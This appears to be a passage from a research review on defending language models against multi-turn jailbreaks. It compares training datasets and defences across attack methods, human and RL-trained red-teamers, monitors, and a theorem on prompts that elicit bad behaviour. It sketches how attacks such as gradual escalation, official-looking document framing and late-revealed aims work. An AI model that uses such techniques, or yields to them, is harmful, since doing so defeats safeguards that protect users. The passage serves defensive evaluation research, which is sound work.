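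Zheng and colleagues reported 84.5% on multi-turn conflicts with the reasoning method, but Liu and colleagues measured 51.7% on the same benchmark, even though the untrained models scored about the same in both studies. This may be because Zheng and colleagues kept their added instruction about the hierarchy in the prompt during testing, while Liu and colleagues don't mention using it. Differences in scoring could also matter. Until someone explains the gap, the higher figure is best treated as what the method can achieve under favourable conditions.

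### What the earlier replies contribute

To find out why rules lose their hold, Liu and colleagues measured how much each role affects the model's next token. They compared the model's probabilities given the full prompt, $P$, with its probabilities after removing that role's text, $Q$. The influence of the role is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

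A text's influence is 0 if removing it changes nothing, and can't exceed about 0.69. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of starting its reply with a capital letter, as the system message requires. If removing the system message lowers that chance to 20%, the system message's influence is about 0.19. If removing the user's text raises the chance only to 90%, the user's influence is about 0.01, so the system message has more influence, as it should.

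In single-turn conversations where the model with role embeddings followed the system's rule, the system message usually had more influence than the user's message. Over several turns, the system's average influence was no longer greater than the user's, even when the model followed the rule. In a test on the untrained model, moving the system message to the end of the prompt didn't restore its greater influence, so the problem isn't just that the user spoke last. But influence is measured by removing text, and a longer conversation has more user text to remove, which alone could raise the user's measured influence. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length can affect the measure, and they treat the pattern as an association.

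Their test of the conversation history is more convincing because it directly changes the suspected cause. When they replaced the assistant's earlier replies with a neutral offer to help, the model followed the system's rule more often. It did best when the earlier replies came from a model that had never seen the user's conflicting instructions. The assistant's own earlier concessions therefore caused much of the failure to follow the rule, which fits Mu and colleagues' results with multi-turn demonstrations.

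This suggests a gap in the training data. The printed *IH-Challenge* tasks contain no earlier replies, and Zheng and colleagues' examples have only one turn, so neither gives the model practice at returning to a rule it has already broken. The fix suggested earlier for refusal data could also work here. It keeps the assistant's concessions in the conversation history but trains the model only on its next reply.

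Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no training. When the user's instructions influence the model more than the system's do, it adjusts the probabilities of the next token to favour the system's. This raised the untrained Llama's accuracy on multi-turn conflicts from 31.2% to 50.7%. In tests on Qwen models, it roughly doubled the time per token. The accuracy of the Qwen model trained to reason about conflicts barely changed (51.7% before, 51.5% after), so the training and this method may be fixing much the same weakness.

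Neither approach determines what the model should do when a user sets a rule and later asks for something that breaks it, because both messages have the same rank. Guo and colleagues instruct their automated monitor to give the later instruction priority. This is reasonable when a user changes their mind about a format, but less clearly so when a user asks the assistant to keep their test scores secret and then requests a report that would normally include them. In a test of such cases, Llama followed the earlier request 80.1% of the time without Liu and colleagues' method and 86.3% of the time with it.

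### Why long tests are scarce

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, but each had only a single user turn, so it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence. On average, the models followed the system over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over instructions planted in tool output only 69.6% of the time. They also did worse when a user's request broke a rule indirectly (83.1%) than when it challenged the rule openly (85.8%). The difference is small, but escalating dialogues rely on indirect conflicts.

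McCauley and colleagues leave long conversations to a separate study. They argue that a fair test has to specify how instructions can legitimately change, how earlier actions affect later decisions, and what correct behaviour looks like at each stage, so adding turns isn't enough. Without these details, a lower score at turn 30 could come from a harder task, a longer prompt or accumulated mistakes rather than from the model getting worse at ranking instructions.

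This is a good reason for caution, but a simple version of the test already seems feasible. A rule such as "always write valid JSON" requires the same thing at turn 50 as at turn 1, and the *IH-Challenge* programs can check compliance at any point. A tester could keep the rule and the final request fixed, vary the number of ordinary turns between them, and add a second version where the final request is compatible with the rule. If the model failed only in the conflicting version, length alone couldn't explain the failure. Real assistants are harder to test this way, because a user may change the task several times and a developer may have good reason to change the rules partway through.

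## Whether protection carries over to unseen attack styles

Developers can't control which attacks people will use on a model. A held-out attack, one whose method contributed nothing to the training data, is therefore a better guide to how well the model will resist attacks in use than one it was trained on. Many tests include something the model hasn't seen before, but often only the harmful goal is new and the attack method was in the training data.

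### What can be new in a test

A test can differ from training in its harmful goals, attacker model, attack method or target model. Suppose the assistant that must never give away a detective novel's ending was trained on conversations where the user narrows down the suspects question by question. With a new goal, the user would try the same approach on another novel. With a new attacker, someone else would ask the questions, perhaps more fluently. A new method might be to ask for help planning a sequel, then ask which characters can appear in it. A new target would be a different assistant trained on the same conversations.

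If an assistant trained to protect one novel's ending also protects the endings of unfamiliar novels, it hasn't just memorized one book. But it may only have learned to become wary when questions about the characters get steadily narrower. That habit would work for any novel and still give no protection against a user who tries a different method, such as asking for help with a sequel. A test that changes the attacker's goal but keeps a familiar method can't distinguish this habit from an understanding of what the user is after.

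According to Lu and colleagues, the harmful goals in SafeMTData were filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench, a benchmark that supplies the goals for many tests. However, a single method, ActorAttack, generated all the dataset's harmful conversations. When a model trained on them resists ActorAttack on HarmBench goals, its protection carries over to new goals, but we still don't know how it would handle another method.

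Overlap can also be harder to spot. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of attack detectors, notes that datasets generated from the same pool of seed examples can share templates even when no conversation appears twice. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't remove this overlap.

### Two datasets tested on each other's attacks

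Rahman and colleagues compared SafeMTData with their own dataset, XGuard-Train, which they generated with the X-Teaming attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general instruction data alone, on general data plus SafeMTData, and on general data plus 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations. They then attacked each version with X-Teaming and ActorAttack, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

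| Model and training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general data only | 80.5 | 44.0 |
| + SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 |
| + XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general data only | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| + SafeMTData | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| + XGuard-Train | 40.9 | 18.2 |

On both models, each dataset protected better than the other against the attack method that produced it (ActorAttack for SafeMTData, X-Teaming for XGuard-Train). A developer who tested with only one of these methods would have chosen the dataset it produced.

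Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData overoptimizes for ActorAttack. The Qwen results fit this well. Fine-tuning on SafeMTData more than halved ActorAttack's success rate but lowered X-Teaming's by less than two points. XGuard-Train has a milder version of the same problem, since it roughly halved X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen but lowered ActorAttack's by only about three points.

The Llama results for X-Teaming are less certain. The 49.1% and 22.6% come from the paper's text, but its table gives 93.7% and 52.2% for the same two models and marks both as using a larger attack budget. The 80.5% for general data has no such mark. The two pairs may come from separate runs, but the paper doesn't confirm this. XGuard-Train does better either way, but how much protection it gave is unclear. The Qwen figures don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

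A separate experiment on the older Llama 3 8B suggests that SafeMTData protects against some other methods. Training on it reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4%, and the paper also lists a fall from 60.0% to 12.0% for Crescendo, another escalating attack. But X-Teaming's success rate rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. X-Teaming's attack plans are more varied, scoring 0.702 on a measure of how much the plans differ from one another, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack. X-Teaming also revises its messages when the model resists, so it may be better at finding whatever the training didn't cover.

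Neither multi-turn dataset helped much against single requests written to disguise a harmful aim. On one such test, the Llama model failed 25.8% of the time with general data, 27.3% with SafeMTData and 23.7% with XGuard-Train. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 27.3%, 26.1% and 28.8%. Earlier studies found that single-turn training also often fails to protect against multi-turn attacks.

### Seven attacks on the same model

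A cross-test with two attacks can't show whether a defence works against attacks in general. The paper on *TRACE*, the defence that assesses the whole conversation before each reply, reports a broader comparison. It tests *TRACE* and six other defences against seven multi-turn attacks with 120 harmful goals, using each defence to protect Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Two of the other defences involve no training on conversations. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, and Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that checks each reply. X-Guard is fine-tuned on XGuard-Train, and Red-Queen-Guard is trained with DPO on the Red Queen pairs. NBF is a filter trained to detect and block conversations that are becoming unsafe. STAIR reasons about safety before replying but was trained only on single-turn examples.

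The table gives attack success rates in percent, where lower is better. The last row gives the average share of harmless requests answered fully in two over-refusal tests. A dagger (†) marks attacks that supplied training conversations for that defence.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard 3 | X-Guard | Red-Queen-Guard | NBF | STAIR | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
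| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 71.7 | 89.2 | 58.3† | 30.8 | 85.8 | 44.2 | 20.8† |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 25.8 | 49.1 | 28.3 | 20.8 | 60.0† | 10.0 | 14.2† |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 11.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 7.5† | 10.0 | 4.2† |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3 | 70.8 | 94.2 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 87.4 | 42.5 | 21.7† |
| ICON | 86.7 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 7.5 | 69.2 | 1.7† |
| FITD | 80.8 | 40.8 | 25.8 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 74.2 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
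| AMA | 48.3 | 25.2 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 31.7 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Average of the seven | 74.9 | 44.0 | 55.1 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 50.6 | 31.4 | 14.5 |
| Harmless requests answered | 93.0 | 61.1 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 53.1 | 93.3 |

Training on an attack method does not guarantee resistance to it. X-Guard failed on 58.3% of goals against X-Teaming, the attack that produced all of its adversarial training data, while Red-Queen-Guard, which had not trained on X-Teaming, failed on 30.8%. NBF failed 60.0% of the time against Crescendo despite having trained on it.

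Success against several unfamiliar methods doesn't guarantee success against the next one. ICON, which places the request inside an official-looking document, succeeded against Red-Queen-Guard 80.0% of the time, close to the 86.7% for the undefended model, even though Red-Queen-Guard's first four results suggest a fairly good general defence. Without ICON, the average attack success rate against Red-Queen-Guard would have been about 30% instead of 37.5%. Over the same six remaining attacks, the average would have been about 41% for X-Guard and 25% for STAIR.

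STAIR was not built for multi-turn attacks, but its average is lower than X-Guard's and Red-Queen-Guard's. Over-refusal of harmless requests probably accounts for some of this. Self-Reminder, which only changes the prompt, matched X-Guard's average, but it also over-refused to a similar degree.

The defences split more sharply on ICON than on any other attack. Five failed on more than 60% of goals, while NBF and *TRACE* failed on fewer than 10%. *TRACE* was trained on ICON, and its failure rate had already fallen to 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. A style this distinctive may be easy to learn from examples but hard to defend against without them. NBF is an exception because it was not trained on ICON, so perhaps these conversations are unusual enough for its filter to detect anyway.

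### Why X-Guard's two results differ

X-Guard's 58.3% can't be compared directly with the 22.6% that Rahman and colleagues reported, because the experiments differ in too many ways, so the gap is not necessarily a failure to replicate. *TRACE* rebuilt X-Guard from the Instruct version of Llama, using 20,000 XGuard-Train conversations instead of 14,000. It also used a newer attacker model, tried three attack strategies per goal instead of ten, drew the goals from two benchmarks instead of one, and had GPT-5.2 judge the replies instead of GPT-4o.

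The undefended model also failed more often in the later test (90.8%, compared with 80.5% in the original test for the version trained on general data), so the attack or the judging was probably tougher. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because XGuard-Train removed 72% of the successful attacks in the original test and only 36% in the later one. Rahman and colleagues' table also reports 52.2% under a larger attack budget, which is much closer to the later result, so the protection may depend heavily on the attack budget.

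The choice of judge could also matter. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that changing the judge can reverse conclusions about whether a defence works. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time, but with those of Llama Guard 3 only 69.1%.

### How much protection carries over

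Two of the seven attacks, FITD and AMA, supplied no training conversations for *TRACE*. Comparing them with the other five gives a rough measure of transfer. The attacks have different starting success rates, so it is fairer to compare the share of successes that training removed:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate with the defence}}{\text{success rate without it}}$$

The average success rate fell from 79.0% to 12.5% on the five attack methods used in training, a reduction of $1 - 12.5/79.0$, or about 84%. On the two held-out methods it fell from 64.6% to 19.6%, a reduction of about 70%. The table repeats this calculation for the other model the researchers trained, for the supervised stage alone, and for two defences trained on none of the seven attacks.

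| Defence | Five methods, before and after | Reduction | FITD and AMA, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* on Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 → 12.5 | 84% | 64.6 → 19.6 | 70% |
| *TRACE* on Llama, supervised stage only | 79.0 → 27.8 | 65% | 64.6 → 32.1 | 50% |
| *TRACE* on Qwen3 8B | 83.5 → 12.5 | 85% | 60.8 → 17.1 | 72% |
| STAIR | 79.0 → 35.2 | 55% | 64.6 → 22.1 | 66% |
| Self-Reminder | 79.0 → 48.3 | 39% | 64.6 → 33.0 | 49% |

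Most of the protection carried over to unseen attack styles, and the result was nearly the same on both models. Reinforcement learning also improved resistance to held-out attacks about as much as to familiar ones, so the model wasn't only getting better at recognizing the attacks it was trained on.

But the gap between 84% and 70% probably understates how much training on an attack helps. All seven attacks were new to STAIR and Self-Reminder, and both did better on FITD and AMA than on the other five. That suggests these two are easier to resist, yet *TRACE* did worse on them. Its lead over STAIR was almost 23 percentage points on the attacks it had trained on and only 2.5 points on FITD and AMA. On AMA, the difference between 19.2% and 20.0% is a single goal out of 120. *TRACE* still has the considerable advantage of answering far more harmless requests.

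The two held-out attacks also gave different results. Training removed 75% of FITD's successes on Llama and 83% on Qwen, about as much as for some of the methods in the training data. For AMA, the reductions were only 60% and 39%. (AMA succeeded against the original Qwen model just 31.7% of the time, so there was less to remove.)

FITD may not have been very new to the model. The training data contained no FITD conversations, but it did include Crescendo, which leads the model through a series of small concessions in much the same way. The *TRACE* paper also cites FITD as one of the sources for gradual escalation, one of the 11 signs of manipulation the model is trained to detect.

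AMA uses an analogy and reveals its real aim only in the final message. According to the study of attack detectors mentioned earlier, existing datasets contain few attacks with a similar structure, in which the last message gives a harmless conversation a harmful purpose. So protection may carry over well to attacks that resemble those used in training and less well to attacks with a different structure. This conclusion is tentative because there were only two held-out methods and each result has a margin of error of about seven points.

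*TRACE* also did well against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated single-prompt attack absent from the training data. With three attempts per goal, the attack's success rate fell from 67.5% to 11.7% on Llama and from 68.3% to 5.8% on Qwen. With ten attempts, it still reached 38.3% on Llama and 16.7% on Qwen.

A more convincing experiment would be to train five versions of the model, each on four of the five training attacks, and test each version on the attack left out. Leaving out ICON would be particularly informative, because we can't tell from the present results whether *TRACE* would resist it without training on it.

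### What the held-out tests kept the same

The two held-out attack methods were new, but the tests reused much else. The training and test goals both came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Qwen3-32B was the main attacker in the tests and had also generated conversations for two of the three attacker–target pairs in the training data. GPT-5.2 judged the replies for all seven attacks, although it followed each attack's own scoring rules.

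Changing only the attack method makes its effect easier to isolate. In actual use, though, people bring new goals and new methods together, so protection could drop more than it does in these tests.

Protection seems to have carried over more easily to a new target model. The training conversations in *TRACE* came from attacks on Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS models, yet the training protected Qwen3 8B about as well as it protected Llama. In *MUSE*, by contrast, preference data from Llama gave a Qwen model much weaker protection than it gave Llama models. One possible reason for the difference is that *TRACE* includes a stage in which each model learns from its own replies.

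The attackers in these tests also had no special knowledge of the defence. Someone who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on instructions planted in material the model reads, argues that attacks made without such knowledge give a useful baseline but don't show what a resourceful attacker could do. FITD and AMA respond to the model's replies, but nobody designed them to get past *TRACE*.

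This evidence also lacks tests with human attackers. In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, human testers often beat earlier defences. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes the study's dataset, which contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, labelled by tactic. But the study came before SafeMTData, Red Queen, XGuard-Train and *TRACE*, so it doesn't show how well training on artificial dialogues protects a model against people. The tests of XGuard-Train and *TRACE* described here used only automated attackers.

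Replaying the 537 conversations against a newer model would be an easy first step, but the testers wrote each message in response to another model. After an unexpected refusal, the next message might make no sense, and the attack would look weaker than it is. A better test would give people live access to a model before and after training, without telling them which version they were attacking.

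## Whether failure is prevented or only comes later

A model can resist an unfamiliar attack for seven turns and still fail at the twentieth. To compare models over conversations that continue, researchers can use the hazard rate from earlier, written here as $h(t)$ for the risk at turn $t$. The chance that a conversation is still safe after $T$ turns is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

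*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this formula to conversations of up to eight turns in which a user tries to persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. The formula works equally well for harmful answers.

Suppose training cuts a constant risk of failure from 10% to 2% per turn. The share of conversations that fail by turn 5 drops from 41% to 10%, but the share that fail by turn 50 drops only from 99.5% to 64%. The turn by which half of the conversations have failed moves from 7 to 35, so the training mostly delays failure.

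To prevent failure, the risk per turn must shrink towards zero as the conversation grows. It must also shrink fast enough to keep the total risk finite, because otherwise failure is still certain, as Shen and colleagues showed for agents. The table adds two invented models whose risk changes during the conversation.

| Risk per turn | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 41% | 99.5% |
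| 2% throughout | 10% | 64% |
| 10% at first, then halving every turn | 18% | 19% |
| 0.1% for five turns, then 5% | 0.5% | 90% |

A developer who tested only up to turn 5 would rank the last model first and the model with the halving risk third, but by turn 50 the model with the halving risk is easily the best.

The last row is plausible. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then decline sharply. It attributes the decline to harmless-looking turns that each shift the context a little until it crosses some threshold. If so, training conversations that average about five turns would cover only the beginning of the decline.

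### Reading the risk from test results

A model that never fails in tests of a few turns may still fail often in longer conversations. If none of 100 conversations fails within five turns, the true failure rate over those turns could still be as high as about 3%, the 95% upper confidence bound. If the risk per turn stayed constant, up to about 26% of conversations would fail by turn 50.

The measured risk of failure per turn can also fall as conversations go on without the model becoming any safer. Suppose half of the harmful goals in a test carry a 20% risk at every turn and the other half carry none. The average risk starts at 10%. By the tenth turn it has dropped to about 2.4%, because most of the conversations about vulnerable goals have already failed and left the test.

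*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of agents that give illicit help, uses a statistical model that avoids this problem. The model gives each harmful goal its own baseline risk, then estimates how factors such as the language of the attack raise or lower that risk. The study counts how many attack strategies an agent has withstood rather than how many turns, but the same method would work for turns.

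### The cost of a successful attack

The *TRACE* paper measures the attacker's effort as well as the success rate. Its Defense Robustness Index is the attacker's average budget per goal divided by the attack success rate, relative to the same quantity for the undefended model. With $b$ for the average budget and $A$ for the attack success rate, it splits into two factors:

$$\text{DRI} = \frac{b_{\text{def}}/A_{\text{def}}}{b_{\text{base}}/A_{\text{base}}} = \frac{A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{def}}} \times \frac{b_{\text{def}}}{b_{\text{base}}}$$

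The fraction with $A$ measures how much rarer successful attacks became, and the fraction with $b$ measures how much longer the attacker's efforts lasted. A defence that only delayed failure would score well on the second measure if the test ran long enough for the attacks to succeed.

The budget counts turns only for the X-Teaming and Crescendo attacks. For the others, it counts attempts, search steps or rewrites of the attack. The table splits the published index for three defences, using the success rates given earlier.

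| Defence and attack | Index | Fewer successes | Longer efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* against X-Teaming | 6.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Red-Queen-Guard against X-Teaming | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| X-Guard against X-Teaming | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| *TRACE* against Crescendo | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| X-Guard against Crescendo | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer successful attacks, which suggests that failures are prevented rather than delayed, but the tests' turn limits make it hard to be sure. An X-Teaming conversation stops after seven turns, and one in which the attack never succeeds counts as seven turns of effort. A conversation in which the model would have failed at turn 8 therefore gets the same score as one in which it would have stayed safe for much longer.

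The turn limit also distorts the effort factor. Suppose ten attacks on the undefended model all succeed at turn 4. Against the defended model, two succeed at turn 4 and eight run to the seven-turn limit, so the average is 6.4 turns. The effort factor is 1.6, even though no successful attack took longer. The factor of 1.5 for *TRACE* could arise in the same way. In the Crescendo figures, failed conversations count as the full ten turns, so a better defence should raise the average by causing more failures. Strangely, the average effort against X-Guard was lower than against the undefended model.

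Survival analysis is a more informative way to handle such limits. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how long agents put off an action that ends their task, and stops every run at 20 steps. It treats an agent that reaches step 20 as censored, meaning that observation ended before the agent took that action, and reports the whole survival curve as well as the average number of steps up to the limit. A curve like this for each defence would show whether the risk was still falling when the test stopped.

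The index also becomes unstable when successes are very rare. Against ICON, the attack that uses official-looking documents, the index is 121.9 for the finished *TRACE* model and 82.9 for the version with only supervised fine-tuning. Their success rates were 1.7% and 2.5%, or two and three successes on 120 goals, so the entire difference comes from one goal.

### Refusals as the attack goes on

Under attack, the *TRACE* model answered fully 97% of the time at the first turn but refused 76% of the time at the seventh. This is encouraging, since a model whose resistance was weakening would probably refuse less often as the conversation went on. Some of the remaining 24% could be cautious answers with no harmful content rather than failures.

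Part of the rise may occur because X-Teaming and Crescendo conversations end once the attack succeeds, so those that reach turn 7 are more likely to be ones where the model was already resisting. Users' messages also tend to become more explicit as an attack approaches its goal, which makes refusing easier. An attacker who kept every message indirect for thirty turns would be a harder test.

The success rates allow a rough estimate of how often longer conversations would fail. X-Teaming had three conversations of up to seven turns for each goal, or up to 21 turns in all, and the defended model resisted throughout for 79.2% of goals. If the risk of failure were the same for every turn and every goal, it would be about 1.1% per turn, compared with 10.7% for the undefended model. At 1.1% per turn, a fifty-turn conversation would fail about 43% of the time. The risk surely varies, and the rising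 refusals suggest that the true figure could be much lower. But it could also be higher if resistance weakens once a conversation is longer than those in training, and these tests can't rule that out.

They also don't build up very long histories. An attempt with FITD, one of the held-out attacks, can use up to 35 queries, but it keeps only the latest 20 messages of the conversation, so the model never has to handle a longer history.

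### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can persist by making repeated attempts as well as by adding turns. The same formula applies, with $h$ as the chance that a given attempt succeeds. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used human testers to measure this chance for GPT-5-Mini-R, which they trained with *IH-Challenge* to follow instructions in order of priority.

The attackers were 127 remote workers across the United States, who could refine their attacks in response to the model's replies. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a model version and a type of task, such as keeping a PIN secret. The prize for each combination was $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually $510 in total, and the workers who succeeded shared it. A worker who was the only one to succeed earned the whole prize, which rewarded effort on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing their methods.

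One version of the model also had a monitor, a second copy that checked each reply for violations. If the monitor caught a violation, the attack didn't count as a success.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut success per task by about two thirds, even though workers tried 60% more often. The rate per attempt is therefore the fairer measure, and it fell by nearly three quarters, though not to zero. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 46 attempts on the original model, 170 on the trained one and 350 with the monitor. Those numbers would be lower for real attackers, who learn from their mistakes, but higher if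 some tasks are practically unbreakable, as they may be.

This is still strong evidence that the training helped, and better than most because the attackers were motivated people. However, their repeated attempts don't show what happens in a single very long conversation.

Guo and colleagues took a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails and trained it by reinforcement learning to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker earned a reward whenever the grading program found that the defender had broken its higher-priority instruction. Its success rate started low and climbed gradually throughout training on all three groups of tasks. This rise shows that the defender still had weaknesses the attacker could learn to exploit. The monitor kept the success rate lower but didn't remove those weaknesses.

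The defender did better in a similar experiment with the agents trained in *CoER*, where the attacker never succeeded more than 0.6% of the time. The difference may come from the tasks, the attackers or the training, so neither result shows what a fixed model can withstand in general. But the OpenAI result is a reason not to assume that a low success rate will last.

### Whether some prompt always works

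There is also a theoretical argument that training can only delay failure. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has some probability of showing a behaviour, some long enough prompt can bring it out.

One analysis treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has weight $\alpha$ before any prompt. Text that the ill-behaved component is more likely to write is evidence for it, so its odds grow as in the Bayesian account of many-shot attacks. The odds start at $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and each sentence of such text multiplies them by about $e^{\beta}$. When $\alpha$ is small, they become even after about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences.

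The theorem is more exact. It scores behaviour from −1 to 1 and assumes that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$. A prompt can then push the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any positive $\varepsilon$, with a length of

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Reducing $\alpha$ increases this length only logarithmically. With $\beta$ at 5, making the bad behaviour a million times less likely at the start adds fewer than three sentences. Raising the intercept in many-shot attacks without changing the slope has the same problem.

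The result depends on three assumptions about the ill-behaved component. It must have some weight at the start, however small. It must remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one as the text gets longer, so that new sentences keep supplying evidence. And it must behave badly on average after every possible prompt.

The assumption of a small starting weight is plausible, because language models give almost any text some probability. The last assumption is much stronger. Training a model to recover after its own bad replies, as Ackerman and Panickssery did for many-shot prompts, might leave no component that keeps misbehaving regardless of the preceding text. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a model, although proving that training had produced one would be very difficult.

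The theorem also concerns a particular kind of prompt, which Wolf and colleagues build by sampling text from the model's ill-behaved component. Three hundred pages of railway timetables give no evidence that the assistant is badly behaved, so the proof doesn't imply that they would make it reveal a novel's ending. An ordinary user can't sample from the ill-behaved component directly, but the researchers showed that a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly can stand in for it.

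In their experiments, very little text was enough. For Meta's older Llama models, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20, which implies a length of about one to six sentences. For Llama 2 13B chat, one fit gave three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed. These tests covered traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the numbers may be quite different for dangerous requests to a model with extensive safety training.

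They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without alignment training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to recognize, so that each bad sentence counts for more.

A conversation gives the model some protection because its own replies become part of the prompt. In a separate theorem with further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues showed that the user then has to write extra text to outweigh the model's good replies. For agreeableness, they estimated that the user needs about 1.5 sentences for each sentence of reply. This supports training models to refuse early, but the protection lasts only while the replies are good. A reply that concedes something would presumably help the attacker.

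### What a finite context window changes

The proof allows prompts of any length, but a real model can process only a limited number of tokens. If the required prompt doesn't fit, the theorem no longer guarantees failure. Wolf and colleagues note that limits on prompt length could therefore, in theory, serve as a guardrail.

For current models, the limit is probably too large to help by itself. A window of a million tokens holds about 50,000 sentences at 20 tokens each. With $\beta$ at 5, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ would have to reach about 250,000 before the prompt in the formula no longer fit, and the estimates are only 18 to 30. Reducing $\beta$ is more promising. If $\ln(1/\alpha)$ were 30, $\beta$ would have to fall below about 0.0006, so each bad sentence could have almost no effect.

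Training could conceivably make the prompt that is guaranteed to break the model too long for its context window. The flattened curves in the smaller many-shot study are at least a sign that bad examples can lose much of their influence. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the length an attacker needs, so shorter prompts may still work. Ruling out the guaranteed prompt would remove one proof of failure without proving that the model is safe.

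### Evidence from longer conversations

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on short escalating dialogues and then tested it on much longer ones with the attack held constant. But for many-shot prompts, Anthropic trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to thirty.

The training in *SaFeR-Steer* lowered the attack success rate of models with 3 billion parameters at every dialogue length tested on an independent benchmark. It also improved survival through turn 8 for both model sizes in the study. But longer dialogues in these tests also contain stronger attacks, and the researchers attribute the decline over a conversation to both length and attack strength. The results therefore don't show how much of the remaining risk came from length alone.

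In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes its multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Its replies in harm-reduction contexts were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been, but it had fewer failed and borderline responses in a new multi-turn test on election integrity. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in conversations than previous models did. That should reduce the risk in early turns, but it could leave later turns unchanged.

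OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers. The improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. In a separate post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attacks seeking forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

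These are substantial improvements, but none of the statements gives a failure rate by turn, and a single average could come from any of the patterns in the first table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that in its alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This also applies to conversations longer than those tested.

*Path to Astra* also mentions better handling of context across conversations. This matters because a user who fails in one conversation can start another, and a model with access only to the current one has no record of the earlier attempts.

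### A test that would decide

The missing experiment is to train a model on conversations of up to $k$ turns and test it on conversations of $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ turns. If $k$ were 5, close to the average in current datasets, the test conversations would have 10, 20 and 40 turns. This is feasible, since successful X-Teaming attacks averaged at most about 5,300 tokens and conversations eight times as long would take only about 42,000.

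A fair comparison gives the attacker the same total number of messages at each conversation length. Otherwise, a model would fail more often in forty-turn conversations than in five-turn ones even if length had no effect on it, because the attacker would have more attempts. A tester could compare one forty-turn conversation with eight separate five-turn conversations. At a constant risk of 2% per turn, either setup would produce at least one failure 55% of the time. If the single long conversation produced failures more often, the accumulated history would be making the model less safe.

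It would also help to separate the effect of a long attack from that of a long conversation. In one version of the test, the attacker would press towards the harmful goal at every turn. In another, the attack would take up only the last five turns, after 5, 15 or 35 turns of harmless conversation. For the assistant that must keep a novel's ending secret, the second version could start with 35 questions about other books before the user asks who had a key to the library. If the model failed only under constant pressure, more training on escalation would make sense. If harmless turns were enough to make it more likely to give in to the later attack, the training would need longer conversations of every kind.

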